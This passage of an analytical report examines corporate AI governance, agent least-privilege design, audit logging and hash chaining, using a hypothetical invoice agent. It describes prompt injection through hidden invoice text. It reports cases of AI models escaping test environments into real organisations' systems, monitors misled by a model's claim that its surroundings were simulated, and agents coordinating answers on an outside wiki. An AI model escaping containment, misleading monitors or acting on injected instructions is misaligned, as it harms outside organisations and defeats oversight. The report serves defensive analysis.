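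Deloitte also has an interest in the answer, because it sells advice on AI, including governance. That is no reason to think it invented or distorted the results, but it may help explain why the report presents the 21% as a warning without comparing it with the small share of companies that had many agents to govern.

### What breached companies told IBM

IBM (2026) provides more recent evidence in its annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, released on 29 July, three weeks after Stone's article. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on legal technology and security, reports in its analysis *Policy without control* (2026) that the researchers conducted 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions.

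Most of the organisations (68%) had no AI governance policy in place. According to ComplexDiscovery, that figure combines the 35% that had no policy at all, down from 41% a year earlier, and the 33% that were still writing one, up from 22%. The share with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%. Specific controls also became less common. For example, 38% of organisations had a strict approval process for new AI systems, down from 45%, and 29% regularly looked for AI tools that staff were using without permission, down from 34%. Only 19% said the people responsible for AI governance worked with the security team.

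These numbers are consistent with Stone's complaint that the control plane often exists only in strategy documents. The 602 organisations in this study had fewer controls than those studied a year earlier, but Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so the difference does not show that companies abandoned their controls.

The study is also relevant to the analogy between the leak and companies' own AI. Of the organisations studied, 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application. The most common causes were in the systems around the model, with compromised connections and add-ons causing 27% of incidents and wrongly configured cloud services causing another 27%. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that rates were similar for open-source and vendor-supplied models, and concludes that many of these breaches came from structural weaknesses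 in the company rather than flaws in a particular model. This conclusion is close to Stone's claim, but it is based on more than a hundred organisations instead of one leak.

Of the organisations with such an incident, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because only 40% of all 602 organisations in the study applied access controls to their AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI incident had access controls, compared with 8% of those with one. A gap that large would be good evidence that access controls matter, but a company that has just had a breach is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper", which would widen the gap even if the controls made no difference. The group with AI incidents was also small, at about 126 organisations.

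Attempts to extract private training data from a model cost an average of $6.07 million per incident, the most of any type of AI incident. Prompt injection was second at $5.89 million, and breaches through connected applications and add-ons cost $4.37 million. ComplexDiscovery argues that these figures complicate IBM's view that the trouble lies in a company's structure and not in the model. They also complicate Stone's use of the leak, because the two costliest kinds of incident involve manipulating or probing a model, and the Discord group needed to do neither.

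Ponemon surveyed the same organisations again in May, a month after the leak, and 456 responded. 78% had heard the recent reports about advanced models such as Mythos, and 85% of those planned to spend more on security. IBM contrasts this with the 64% who had planned to spend more after their own breach, which suggests that the news about Mythos frightened companies more than an actual attack did. ComplexDiscovery warns that the two percentages describe different groups. The 85% amounts to about 303 organisations, or 66% of everyone who answered in May. Some of those who had not heard of the models may also have planned to spend more, but the follow-up gives little evidence that the news changed many plans. Ponemon also asked about the models' abilities, not the leak.

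ComplexDiscovery lists further limits that apply to all of IBM's figures. Ponemon did not choose the organisations at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error or extend the results to companies in general. The researchers think their method favoured organisations with better security programmes than most, which would make the true state of governance worse than reported. But every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, which might make the figures worse than the truth. The researchers did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed. IBM, which paid for the study, sells the kind of security software that the findings favour.

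### What a company's rating of itself can show

Deloitte and IBM both relied on what people reported about their own organisations. Such answers show what senior people believe, which affects what they will spend money on, and can show where they think their companies are weakest. In Deloitte's survey, 30% considered their organisation highly prepared in risk and governance for AI generally, while 21% reported mature governance for agents. Respondents may have interpreted these terms differently, but the gap suggests that they found agents harder to govern than AI in general.

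An executive's rating of their own company cannot show whether a control works. At the time of the leak, Anthropic was arguing in court that it applied strict controls to its most capable models. An Anthropic executive surveyed on 6 April could have given the company a high rating in good faith, but that rating would have been wrong about the contractor's account, which was probably one of thousands and which the executive had no particular reason to think about.

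A company that has tested its agents thoroughly may also hesitate to call its governance mature because it knows many of their weaknesses, while one that has never tested them may see no problem. One AI leader Deloitte interviewed discovered that their organisation had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running. Before that, the leader might have described its governance favourably.

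A company can more easily say truthfully whether it has a written AI policy than whether its governance is mature, so IBM's 32% is more informative than Deloitte's 21%. But a company can also have a policy that nobody reads. Testing the controls would give the best evidence. The manufacturer could send its agent a fake invoice for €6,000, above the limit of €5,000, and see whether the controls stop the payment. It could also ask a contractor who left last month to try to log in. Stone himself advises companies to test their controls with simulated breaches. Neither survey reports how often companies do this or how many pass. The closest figure is IBM's finding that 25% of breached organisations tested their AI by attacking it. Of six governance controls, this was the only one that was more common than in the previous year's sample.

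The surveys support a modest version of Stone's claim. In two large groups of companies, most did not report that they had finished setting up governance for their AI. The surveys do not show that four in five companies with working agents have failed to govern them.

### Whether governance speeds up adoption

Stone argues that companies with controls already in place buy AI faster and have easier conversations with regulators, though he expects readers to think governance will slow them down. He adds that the cost of repairing a system after something goes wrong "consistently exceeds" the cost of building in the controls from the start. He offers no figures or examples to support these claims.

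The claim is plausible for systems that companies will actually use. Deloitte lists security reviews and compliance checks among the work that separates a small trial from a system in daily operation. The manufacturer will eventually have to answer its bank's questions about the invoice agent. Answering may take days if the programmers have kept records and set limits from the beginning, but months if they have to rebuild the agent first. Deloitte also reports that companies gain more value from AI when senior leaders actively help govern it, but it gives no numbers, and well-run companies may simply be better at both governing AI and gaining value from it.

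Most AI experiments never reach regular use. Only 25% of Deloitte's respondents had moved at least 40% of theirs to that stage. A company that built complete controls for every trial would spend much of its effort on projects it later dropped. It would probably save time by starting with simple limits, such as letting a trial agent read invoices but not pay them, and adding the other controls if it decides to keep the agent.

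Stone overlooked a recent case involving Anthropic itself that supports his argument. In June, the US government imposed export controls that required the company to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. With a working check, it could have kept serving American customers during the nearly three weeks that the controls lasted. But hardly any company would have built one before the order, and asking every new customer for a passport would have slowed sales from the first day.

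## Limiting what people, contractors and AI agents can reach

In the April leak, a contractor's genuine account gave access to a model that it should not have been able to reach. Least privilege, the first of Stone's controls, requires a company to know who is asking for access, what they need for the current task and when that need ends.

### From login to revocation

Suppose a tester at the manufacturer's contractor needs to read purchase orders for one afternoon. She proves who she is, for example with a password and a code from her phone. The manufacturer's system then checks whether she may read the purchase order database. If she may, the system issues a token, which is a short, digitally signed statement of who she is, what she may do and when her permission ends. Her software attaches the token to every request, and the database checks the signature and the expiry time before it answers.

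If a tester loses her laptop, the manufacturer has to revoke her token, meaning cancel it before it expires. The token's signature remains valid, so the database must also check a current list of revoked tokens. Somebody has to notice that the access should end, and the contractor may know this weeks before its client does. A short token lifetime limits the damage from such delays. A tester who leaves next month cannot use a token that expires this evening, provided that the system checks her permission again before issuing another.

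Many AI projects skip most of these steps and give the software an API key that works until someone cancels it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that an API key does not prove identity, so anyone who obtains it can use it, usually for everything the service offers. Programmers also tend to leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

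Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession prevents much of this by making the sender prove, with each request, that it holds a secret cryptographic key as well as the token. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

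### Rules based on roles and rules based on circumstances

Most companies start by attaching permissions to roles. Everyone in accounts payable, for example, can read invoices and pay suppliers from their first day. This is simple to run, but people accumulate permissions as they change jobs, and those permissions don't depend on the circumstances of a request. The role that lets a clerk pay a known supplier €4,200 on a Tuesday morning would also let somebody using the clerk's account pay a new supplier €48,000 from an unfamiliar laptop at three the next morning.

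Context-aware rules also use facts about the request, such as the amount, the recipient, the device and the task. A role-based rule might let an evaluator's account open every model that Anthropic is testing, whereas a context-aware rule would let it open Mythos Preview only while the evaluator was assigned to test that model. Context-aware access requires writing more rules and keeping more facts up to date, and the evaluator cannot work if nobody records the assignment.

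### Why a secret address is not enough

After the leak, eSecurity Planet advised companies to use "non-predictable endpoints", among other measures. The Discord group found Mythos by following a naming pattern, so an address ending in a long random string would have hindered them because they couldn't have guessed it.

However, everyone who uses the model needs its address, so copies collect in their software, error reports and messages, and a worker can easily pass it to a friend. The company cannot withdraw the address from one person without changing it for everyone, and it cannot tell from the address who sent a request. If knowing the address is enough to use the model, the address is a shared password that nobody treats as secret. A permission check still works when the address is public. An unpredictable address is a useful extra obstacle, but only alongside such a check.

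### An identity for each agent

Employees often get an agent working by giving it their own login. If the finance director does this with the invoice agent, it can read everything she can read, and the company cannot tell her payments from the agent's. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities that are also tied to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Systems would check that evidence at every critical operation. If someone altered the invoice agent's code overnight, the payment system would reject its old identity.

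An agent also needs authority from someone. The head of accounts might authorize the invoice agent to pay approved invoices, a small part of what she may do herself. The agent's token should name both her and the agent. This becomes harder when the agent passes work to another agent, such as one that reads scanned documents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned NIST in March that identity becomes unclear when agents create sub-agents or delegate to other agents.

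*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) proposes that each delegated permission in such a chain must cover the same action on the same resource as the original. It cannot allow more uses or expire later than the original, and it must permit fewer further delegations. For example, if the invoice agent may open the mailbox ten times before noon, it can let the helper open it five times before eleven. It cannot give the helper access that lasts until one o'clock, or turn permission to read into permission to pay. In the controlled tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated permissions or reuse them in unrelated sessions.

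### Agents that act for people with fewer rights

Suppose a warehouse worker at the manufacturer isn't allowed to see what colleagues earn, but a programmer has given the invoice agent access to the payroll system so that it can also reimburse expenses. The worker asks the agent what the night shift is paid. The agent answers without a stolen password or a failed check, because the payroll system checks only the agent's permissions. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

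One remedy is to limit the agent to actions that both it and the person asking are allowed to take, so the worker would get no answer about wages. This does not protect the manufacturer from a thief who hides instructions in an invoice, because the agent is then working for the head of accounts, who is allowed to pay suppliers, and the thief only changes whom it pays.

The system therefore also has to track where information came from. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's design, the company marks certain details, such as a payment's recipient, as sensitive. The system rejects a sensitive detail if it appears only in untrusted material, such as an email from outside the company.

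*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) attaches two labels to information: who may see it and how far the company trusts it. When an agent combines two pieces of information, only people cleared for both may receive the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. Applied strictly, these rules soon prevent an agent from doing ordinary work. After reading the payroll, for example, it could not send a warehouse worker a delivery time. APPA therefore lets a temporary copy of the agent read the restricted material and return one answer from a fixed list, such as "matches" or "does not match". The main agent remains free to act, although a manipulated copy could still return the wrong answer from the list.

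### What the invoice agent may do

An agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). The paper gives two reasons why least privilege is harder here than with ordinary software. A model can perform many different jobs, so nobody can read its needs off its code, and the person who writes the request may know nothing about security. The invoice agent is one of the easier cases because its job is narrow and the manufacturer knows it in advance. Its permissions might look like this:

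| Action | Permission | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | The invoice folder of the accounts mailbox | End of the working day |
| Look up orders and suppliers | Read only | End of the working day |
| Pay an invoice | One payment of up to €5,000, to a bank account already in the supplier file | After one use or 30 seconds |
| Change a supplier's bank details | None | Not applicable |
| Read the payroll | None | Not applicable |

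The payment permission is adapted from a banking policy in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's paper. Under that policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, can be used once and requires the agent to have looked up the balance first. The manufacturer would require a matching purchase order instead of the balance lookup.

When the €4,200 invoice for steel brackets arrives, the agent finds the order and requests permission to pay. The control plane checks that the order exists, the amount is below the limit and the account number matches the supplier file. It then issues a single-use token for the payment system. If hidden text in the invoice led the agent to request payment to a thief's account, the control plane would refuse because that account number would not be in the supplier file.

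These rules still leave gaps. A dishonest supplier already on file could send ten invoices for €4,900 each, and the agent could obtain a token for each one. To prevent this, the manufacturer needs a daily limit for each supplier and a rule that each order can justify only one payment. The arrangement also relies on the supplier file being correct. If a thief persuades an employee to enter new bank details there, the agent will pay the thief with a valid token. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system cannot compensate for a policy that relies on the wrong source.

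Their system can also make it easier to disrupt payments. It gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1. By default, each refused request lowers the score by 30%, and each normal action raises it by 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. Even an agent with a perfect score would fall to 0.7 after one refusal and need 41 normal actions before it could send money again. A thief who could not steal from the manufacturer might still halt its payments by sending an invoice that tricked the agent into making a forbidden request. The researchers tried 23 combinations of settings without blocking a legitimate request, but each trial included only one such request.

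### The cost in unfinished tasks

Agents with broad rights are easy to misuse. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes tests of four models with real tools. Each model faced 500 attacks in each of two agent modes. On average, 90.55% of the attacks succeeded in one mode and 79.05% in the other. More capable models tended to do worse because they were better at following complicated instructions, including the attacker's.

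Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured how well tight permissions stop attacks and how much ordinary work they prevent. They used AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work, and 949 versions that contain an attack. When an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had no permission checks, 33.23% of the attacks succeeded. With the checks, none did, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. If the manufacturer's agent failed to process the same share of 300 invoices a week, a clerk would have to handle about 22 of them.

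The older GPT-4o was harder to protect. With permission checks, 5.09% of attacks on it still succeeded, down from 45.63% without them. Some of these remaining attacks aimed only to make the model write something, which a check on its tools cannot prevent. Others exploited details that the researchers' policy did not mark as sensitive or untrusted.

A rival system called Progent stopped attacks about as well as AGENTCAP, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks under it. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.04% under Progent and 78.35% under AGENTCAP. Progent has the model write a new policy for each task, and these policies often allowed only the values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate requests with other values. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports a wider difference. Its own system, SEAgent, completed as many tasks as an unprotected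 agent, while IsolateGPT lost up to 34%. Both papers compare a new system with its competitors, which gives their authors a reason to choose favourable tests. But their results make it likely that the number of tasks lost depends heavily on how well the rules fit the work.

That is also the main reason for caution about the 7.2-point figure. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had the task descriptions when they wrote their policies. They did not adjust the policies afterwards, but a company rarely knows so precisely what its employees will ask for. The invoice agent might come close to the published result, while a general office assistant would probably lose more. They also ran each test only once and did not test attackers who study the rules and adapt to them, so the absence of successful attacks does not mean that none are possible.

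Developers can also train a model to use less authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that, in a study of 400 tasks, such training reduced the rate at which agents exceeded the authority they needed by 6.99 percentage points. The paper recommends using the training alongside permission checks, not in place of them. The manufacturer should follow that advice, because a thief could succeed with a single invoice on which the training fails.

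### Standards for agent identity

NIST has started work on agent identity but has not finished a practical guide. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked companies how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent should prove that it acts on someone's behalf. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference listing for 10 November that describes the demonstration project as still planned. Meanwhile, NIST has begun a series of blog posts. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

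Companies can already use several older standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a service issue tokens with limited rights, SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM creates and removes accounts across many systems at once. Newer specifications address problems that agents make worse. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a permission as narrow as one payment to one supplier, whereas older tokens often grant access to payments in general. Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to carry the limits on a permission through a chain of people and agents.

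The first NIST project will cover agents inside a company and exclude those from untrusted sources. It would therefore help the manufacturer control its own invoice agent, but not decide what a supplier's agent may do when it sends a query about a late payment.

### Was a leak "bound to happen"?

David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the April leak "was bound to happen", and that each addition to the group with access made a leak more likely. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of leaking access during a year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, this is about 39% for 500 people and 99% for 5,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published how many people could use Mythos Preview or measured how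 often such people leak access.

People's risks are not independent either, because colleagues share the same login system, training and managers. Suppose the 5,000 people work in 50 companies of 100, and each company has a 0.1% chance of a failure that exposes all its accounts. Each person's risk is unchanged, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 99% to about 5%. When a leak does happen, it exposes 100 accounts instead of one.

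People also differ in how likely they are to leak. Someone in a group that hunts for unreleased models might have a 50% chance of leaking, which would add as much risk as about 700 people with a 0.1% chance each.

This difference matters because outsiders got in on the first day, if the anonymous source is right about the date. With 5,000 people and a yearly risk of 0.1% each, the chance of a leak on any particular day is only about 1.4%. Lindner's argument explains why a leak would happen eventually, but an enthusiast who already had a working account is a much better explanation for one on the first day. Lindner was also counting people at the companies Anthropic had chosen as partners, whereas the group got in through a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models.

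His reasoning still applies to Anthropic's newer limits on users. Glasswing has about 200 member organisations, and the access tier they are moving into allows each up to 25 users. If every organisation used all 25, about 5,000 people would have access, and with *p* at 0.1% a leak within a year would again be almost certain. The background checks and company-controlled devices that Anthropic now requires are meant to lower *p*. If they reduced it to 0.01%, the chance would fall back to 39%. A company with thousands of users should therefore plan for at least one account being misused and limit what each account can open.

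### Whether per-model permissions would have stopped the leak

A per-model permission lets an account use only the models on a list, which blocks any that the developer adds later. A user who guesses a new model's address or types its name into a request gets only an error message.

Per-model permissions for individual workers would probably have prevented the leak. If the worker's account had a general permission for unreleased models, a per-model list would have stopped the Discord group at its first request. If the account worked because Anthropic had approved the whole contractor, the list would also have had to specify individual workers. No list would have helped if the worker was assigned to test Mythos, because the account would have been on it. That seems unlikely, because an assigned tester would not have needed to guess where the model was, and the assignment would not explain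 the group's reported access to other unreleased models.

The answer would be firmer if Anthropic disclosed how its servers decided which accounts could use Mythos, and whether the contractor had any part in that decision. It also depends on whether the worker still had the job. If the job had ended, prompt revocation or a short-lived credential would have kept the group out even without a per-model list, but a current worker could have received a new credential by logging in each morning.

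## Keeping records that show who did what

An AI agent can stay within its permissions and still pay the wrong amount, and a contractor's worker can misuse an account the company gave them. In either case, the company has to reconstruct what happened. Stone's second control is therefore an audit log, a time-ordered record of each action and who or what took it.

### What the log has to hold

A bank's records might show that the manufacturer's invoice agent sent €4,200 at 10:42. With ordinary software, a programmer could read the code to work out why. An agent's decision also depends on the model, its instructions and whatever text it read that morning, so the log has to preserve those too. For the steel brackets, it might contain:

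| What the log records | Entry for this payment |
|---|---|
| Person the agent acted for | The head of accounts |
| Agent identity | The invoice agent, with the serial number of the token it used |
| Model version | The exact release that answered |
| Instructions | Version 14 of the standing instructions and the task for the day |
| Data retrieved | Copies of the invoice and the purchase order as they stood at 10:41 |
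| Tool calls | Read invoice, look up order, request payment, each with its time and details |
| Approvals | Automatic, because the amount was under €5,000 |
| Result | €4,200 paid, with the bank's reference number |

Every entry also carries the same task number, so that a clerk can gather them later from several systems.

The log should include copies of the documents because someone may edit the order next week. It should also name the model that answered, not just the one the software requested, because the two can differ. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. The log should leave out the token itself because anyone who read the log could try to use it.

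The control plane should write these entries, not the agent, because a thief who can use text hidden in an invoice to trick the agent into making a payment can also trick it into writing a false record of that payment.

### Tracing a mistaken payment

Suppose the supplier bills the manufacturer €4,200, then finds that some of the brackets were faulty and emails a credit note for €600. The agent pays the full €4,200. A clerk notices a month later and wants to know why.

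She starts with the bank statement and uses the bank's reference number to find the payment record, then uses the task number to find everything else. The agent made the payment under its own identity, so she can rule out a colleague paying by hand. No person approved the payment, so she has no approver to ask.

The tool calls show that the agent never saw the credit note, so the model didn't read it and ignore it. The agent opened only one invoice and one order, and the saved copies both give the amount as €4,200. The instructions weren't at fault either, because they told the agent to subtract any credit note in the invoice folder. The clerk eventually finds the credit note in the general correspondence folder, where an automatic sorting rule had put it. The agent couldn't open it there because it had permission to read only the invoice folder.

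The manufacturer can test this explanation by giving the same version of the model the same instructions and documents, plus the credit note. Because a model's answers vary, the manufacturer should run the test perhaps 20 times. If the agent requests €3,600 nearly every time, the missing credit note caused the mistake, and the manufacturer should change the sorting rule. Without copies of what the agent had read, the manufacturer might have blamed the model, switched to a more expensive one and continued to overpay.

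The log lets the clerk reconstruct what the agent did, but a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Anthropic admitted in September that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

### Chaining the records

Someone who stole money through the agent, or a programmer embarrassed by a mistake, might edit the log afterwards. A technique called hash chaining makes such edits detectable.

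A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a good one, changing a single comma produces a completely different value, and finding another text with the same value is impractical. In a chained log, the system calculates a value for each record from that record and the value before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, recordᵢ is the current record, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the value stored with the previous one. Each value therefore depends on every earlier record.

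This example replaces the hash function with simple arithmetic to show the effect. The calculation starts with 1. For each payment, it multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the amount in euros and keeps the last three digits. The table shows what happens if someone later changes the first payment from €4,200 to €3,600.

| Payment | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| First (€4,200, changed to €3,600) | 207 | 607 |
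| Second (€850) | 299 | 099 |
| Third (€1,310) | 403 | 003 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 003 at the end instead of the original 403. This arithmetic is easy to get around, because changing €4,200 to €5,200 would leave all three values the same. A real hash function makes such a substitution impractical to find.

However, a person who controls the whole log can change a record and then recalculate every later value so the chain looks correct again. To guard against this, the manufacturer should regularly send the latest value to someone outside that person's control, such as its auditor. If the auditor received 403 on Friday, it can detect any later change to the payments recorded up to then. An insider could still alter or delete anything recorded since, but sending the value every hour limits the exposed records to at most an hour's worth.

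Chaining cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, or a record that was false from the start. If a programmer gives the agent a second route to the bank and forgets to connect it to the log, the agent can make payments there and the chain will still look intact. The manufacturer can catch both problems by comparing its log with records that somebody else keeps. Each payment on the bank statement should match one entry in the log, with the same amount and recipient. The comparison is harder when the agent only reads something, such as the payroll, because the bank has no record of it and the only other record may be the payroll system's own log.

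### Records that nobody read

Even a complete log helps only if someone reviews it. The April leak reportedly went on for two weeks before journalists asked Anthropic about it, and problems in the company's own security tests went unnoticed for much longer.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins at real organisations, which it disclosed at the end of the month. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The earliest break-in dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the records for about three months before Anthropic found it.

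Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations before it published its account, and they had not detected the activity either. In the most serious incident, Claude had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

The July review also missed a set of test runs, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of those runs contained the fourth incident, from January.

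The search that followed covered roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude never reviewed the other 98%, so the result depends on the first pass having flagged any serious incidents. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the periods in question.

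Anthropic wrote in August that it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The four incidents involved seven test runs in total. A company that checks a random 1% of its runs has only about a 7% chance of including at least one of seven bad ones, and checking 10% raises that to only 52%. Sampling works much better for common mistakes. If the invoice agent gets one payment in 20 wrong, a clerk who checks 50 payments has a 92% chance of finding at least one error.

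Each of the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work. In the January run, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, the model tried to abandon its impossible task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried seven more times. Anyone who had seen a few of those attempts would have had good reason to look more closely.

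Anthropic has since added live monitors to its tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reported that these monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because the company built the monitors after learning what to look for.

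Some of its other new monitors did worse and would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. They read transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. The manufacturer should therefore have its monitor compare each payment with the order and the supplier file, instead of judging whether the agent's explanation sounds reasonable.

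A company may also fail to look in the right place. Muncaster reports that independent researchers found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to share answers during a research task, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said companies need to be able to detect such behaviour before they can have rules for reporting it.

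### The intrusion by Cathedral

Anthropic says it noticed an intrusion much faster in October. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. The search was part of a programme in which Anthropic rewards researchers for reporting flaws.

The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, relays the draft's claim that the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through business software from other suppliers. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The company confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales,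 personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) quotes an Anthropic representative as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic had cut off access the same day. If so, the monitoring worked far better than it had during the April leak or the security tests. But "some" implies that it missed the rest. Cutting off access the same day limits an intrusion but doesn't undo it, since an agent can copy a great deal in a few hours.

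The two companies disagree about what else happened. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all of its activity, while Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits from a dramatic finding, and Anthropic benefits from appearing to be in control. Complete logs from the affected systems could probably settle the dispute, but neither company has published any.

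Anthropic also said it had found no sign of anyone else using the same flaws, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. But if the suppliers' software logged little, or kept its logs only briefly, there might be no record of an earlier intruder.

Anthropic had expanded its monitoring since April, which may partly explain the faster detection. Cathedral's agents were also easier to notice than the Discord group because the agents were searching for ways into personnel and sales systems, while the group used a working account to ask a model for simple websites.

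### Logs that contain private information

A log that can be used to explain a payment also contains names, bank details and prices. At a hospital or a law firm, it would contain much more sensitive material. This makes the log a target, like the meeting transcripts and messages that Cathedral reached.

Many companies in regulated industries have therefore wanted zero data retention from their AI suppliers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement, the supplier analyses requests and answers and then discards them. But Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days when it released Fable 5 in June, because sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts. Someone with ten stolen accounts could use each one to request a different harmless-looking part of an attack. A system that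 checks each request separately and then discards it cannot connect the parts.

Some customers found this difficult to accept, and on 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. They send any alerts directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the data. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and transferring the data. The system entered public beta in November, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards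 for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026).

"Zero data retention" here means only that Anthropic does not keep the data. As the technology news site The Stack noted, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. This largely settles the conflict between a bank and its AI supplier, but it does little for the bank's employees, who may not want their employer to keep every question they ask the model.

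Help Net Security pointed out that the customer now also has to provide the staff who deal with alerts. Staff can easily mishandle them. Anthropic's own reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic's announcement leaves open what happens if a customer ignores an alert, or if the employee who receives it is the person misusing the model.

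The manufacturer would still need its own log, because a system built to detect cyberattacks will not flag a €600 overpayment. Hash chaining that log conflicts with privacy, because deleting someone's personal details from a record breaks the chain. The manufacturer can avoid this by storing each document outside the chain with a random number, and putting only a hash of the two together in the chained record. If it later deletes both, the chain remains intact and nobody can recover the text. Without the random number, someone who knew that a deleted document contained only a salary could hash every plausible salary until one matched.

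The manufacturer must also decide how long to keep its records, subject to any legal minimum. Keeping records for 30 days would have covered the two weeks of the April leak. But if Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the January incident or the earliest one from April. A company can keep the list of actions for years and delete the documents sooner, which protects privacy better but makes mistakes harder to explain. If the manufacturer had deleted its copies of the documents after two weeks, the clerk would have seen that the agent paid €4,200 but not what it had read.

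### Whether better records would have shortened the leak

A log does not block requests, so it could not have kept the Discord group out of Mythos Preview on the first day. But if someone had been watching the log, the access might have ended much sooner.

A monitor that looked for dangerous requests would probably have missed the group, whose members reportedly asked for simple websites partly to avoid detection. It would have worked better to compare the accounts that used Mythos Preview each day with the list of people Anthropic had approved. If the contractor's worker was not on that list, the first comparison would have revealed the account, and the group might have had access to the model for one day instead of two weeks. Anthropic could also have used the list to block the account, but the daily comparison would still be useful if someone had set up the block incorrectly.

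The comparison would have been harder if Anthropic had approved the contractor as a company and recorded only its name. The contractor would then have had to check which of its workers were using the model. If the worker had shared the credentials with other members, even a log with individual names would have listed all their requests under one person's name. Simultaneous requests from distant places might have revealed the sharing.

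## Human approval, stopping and undoing an agent's actions

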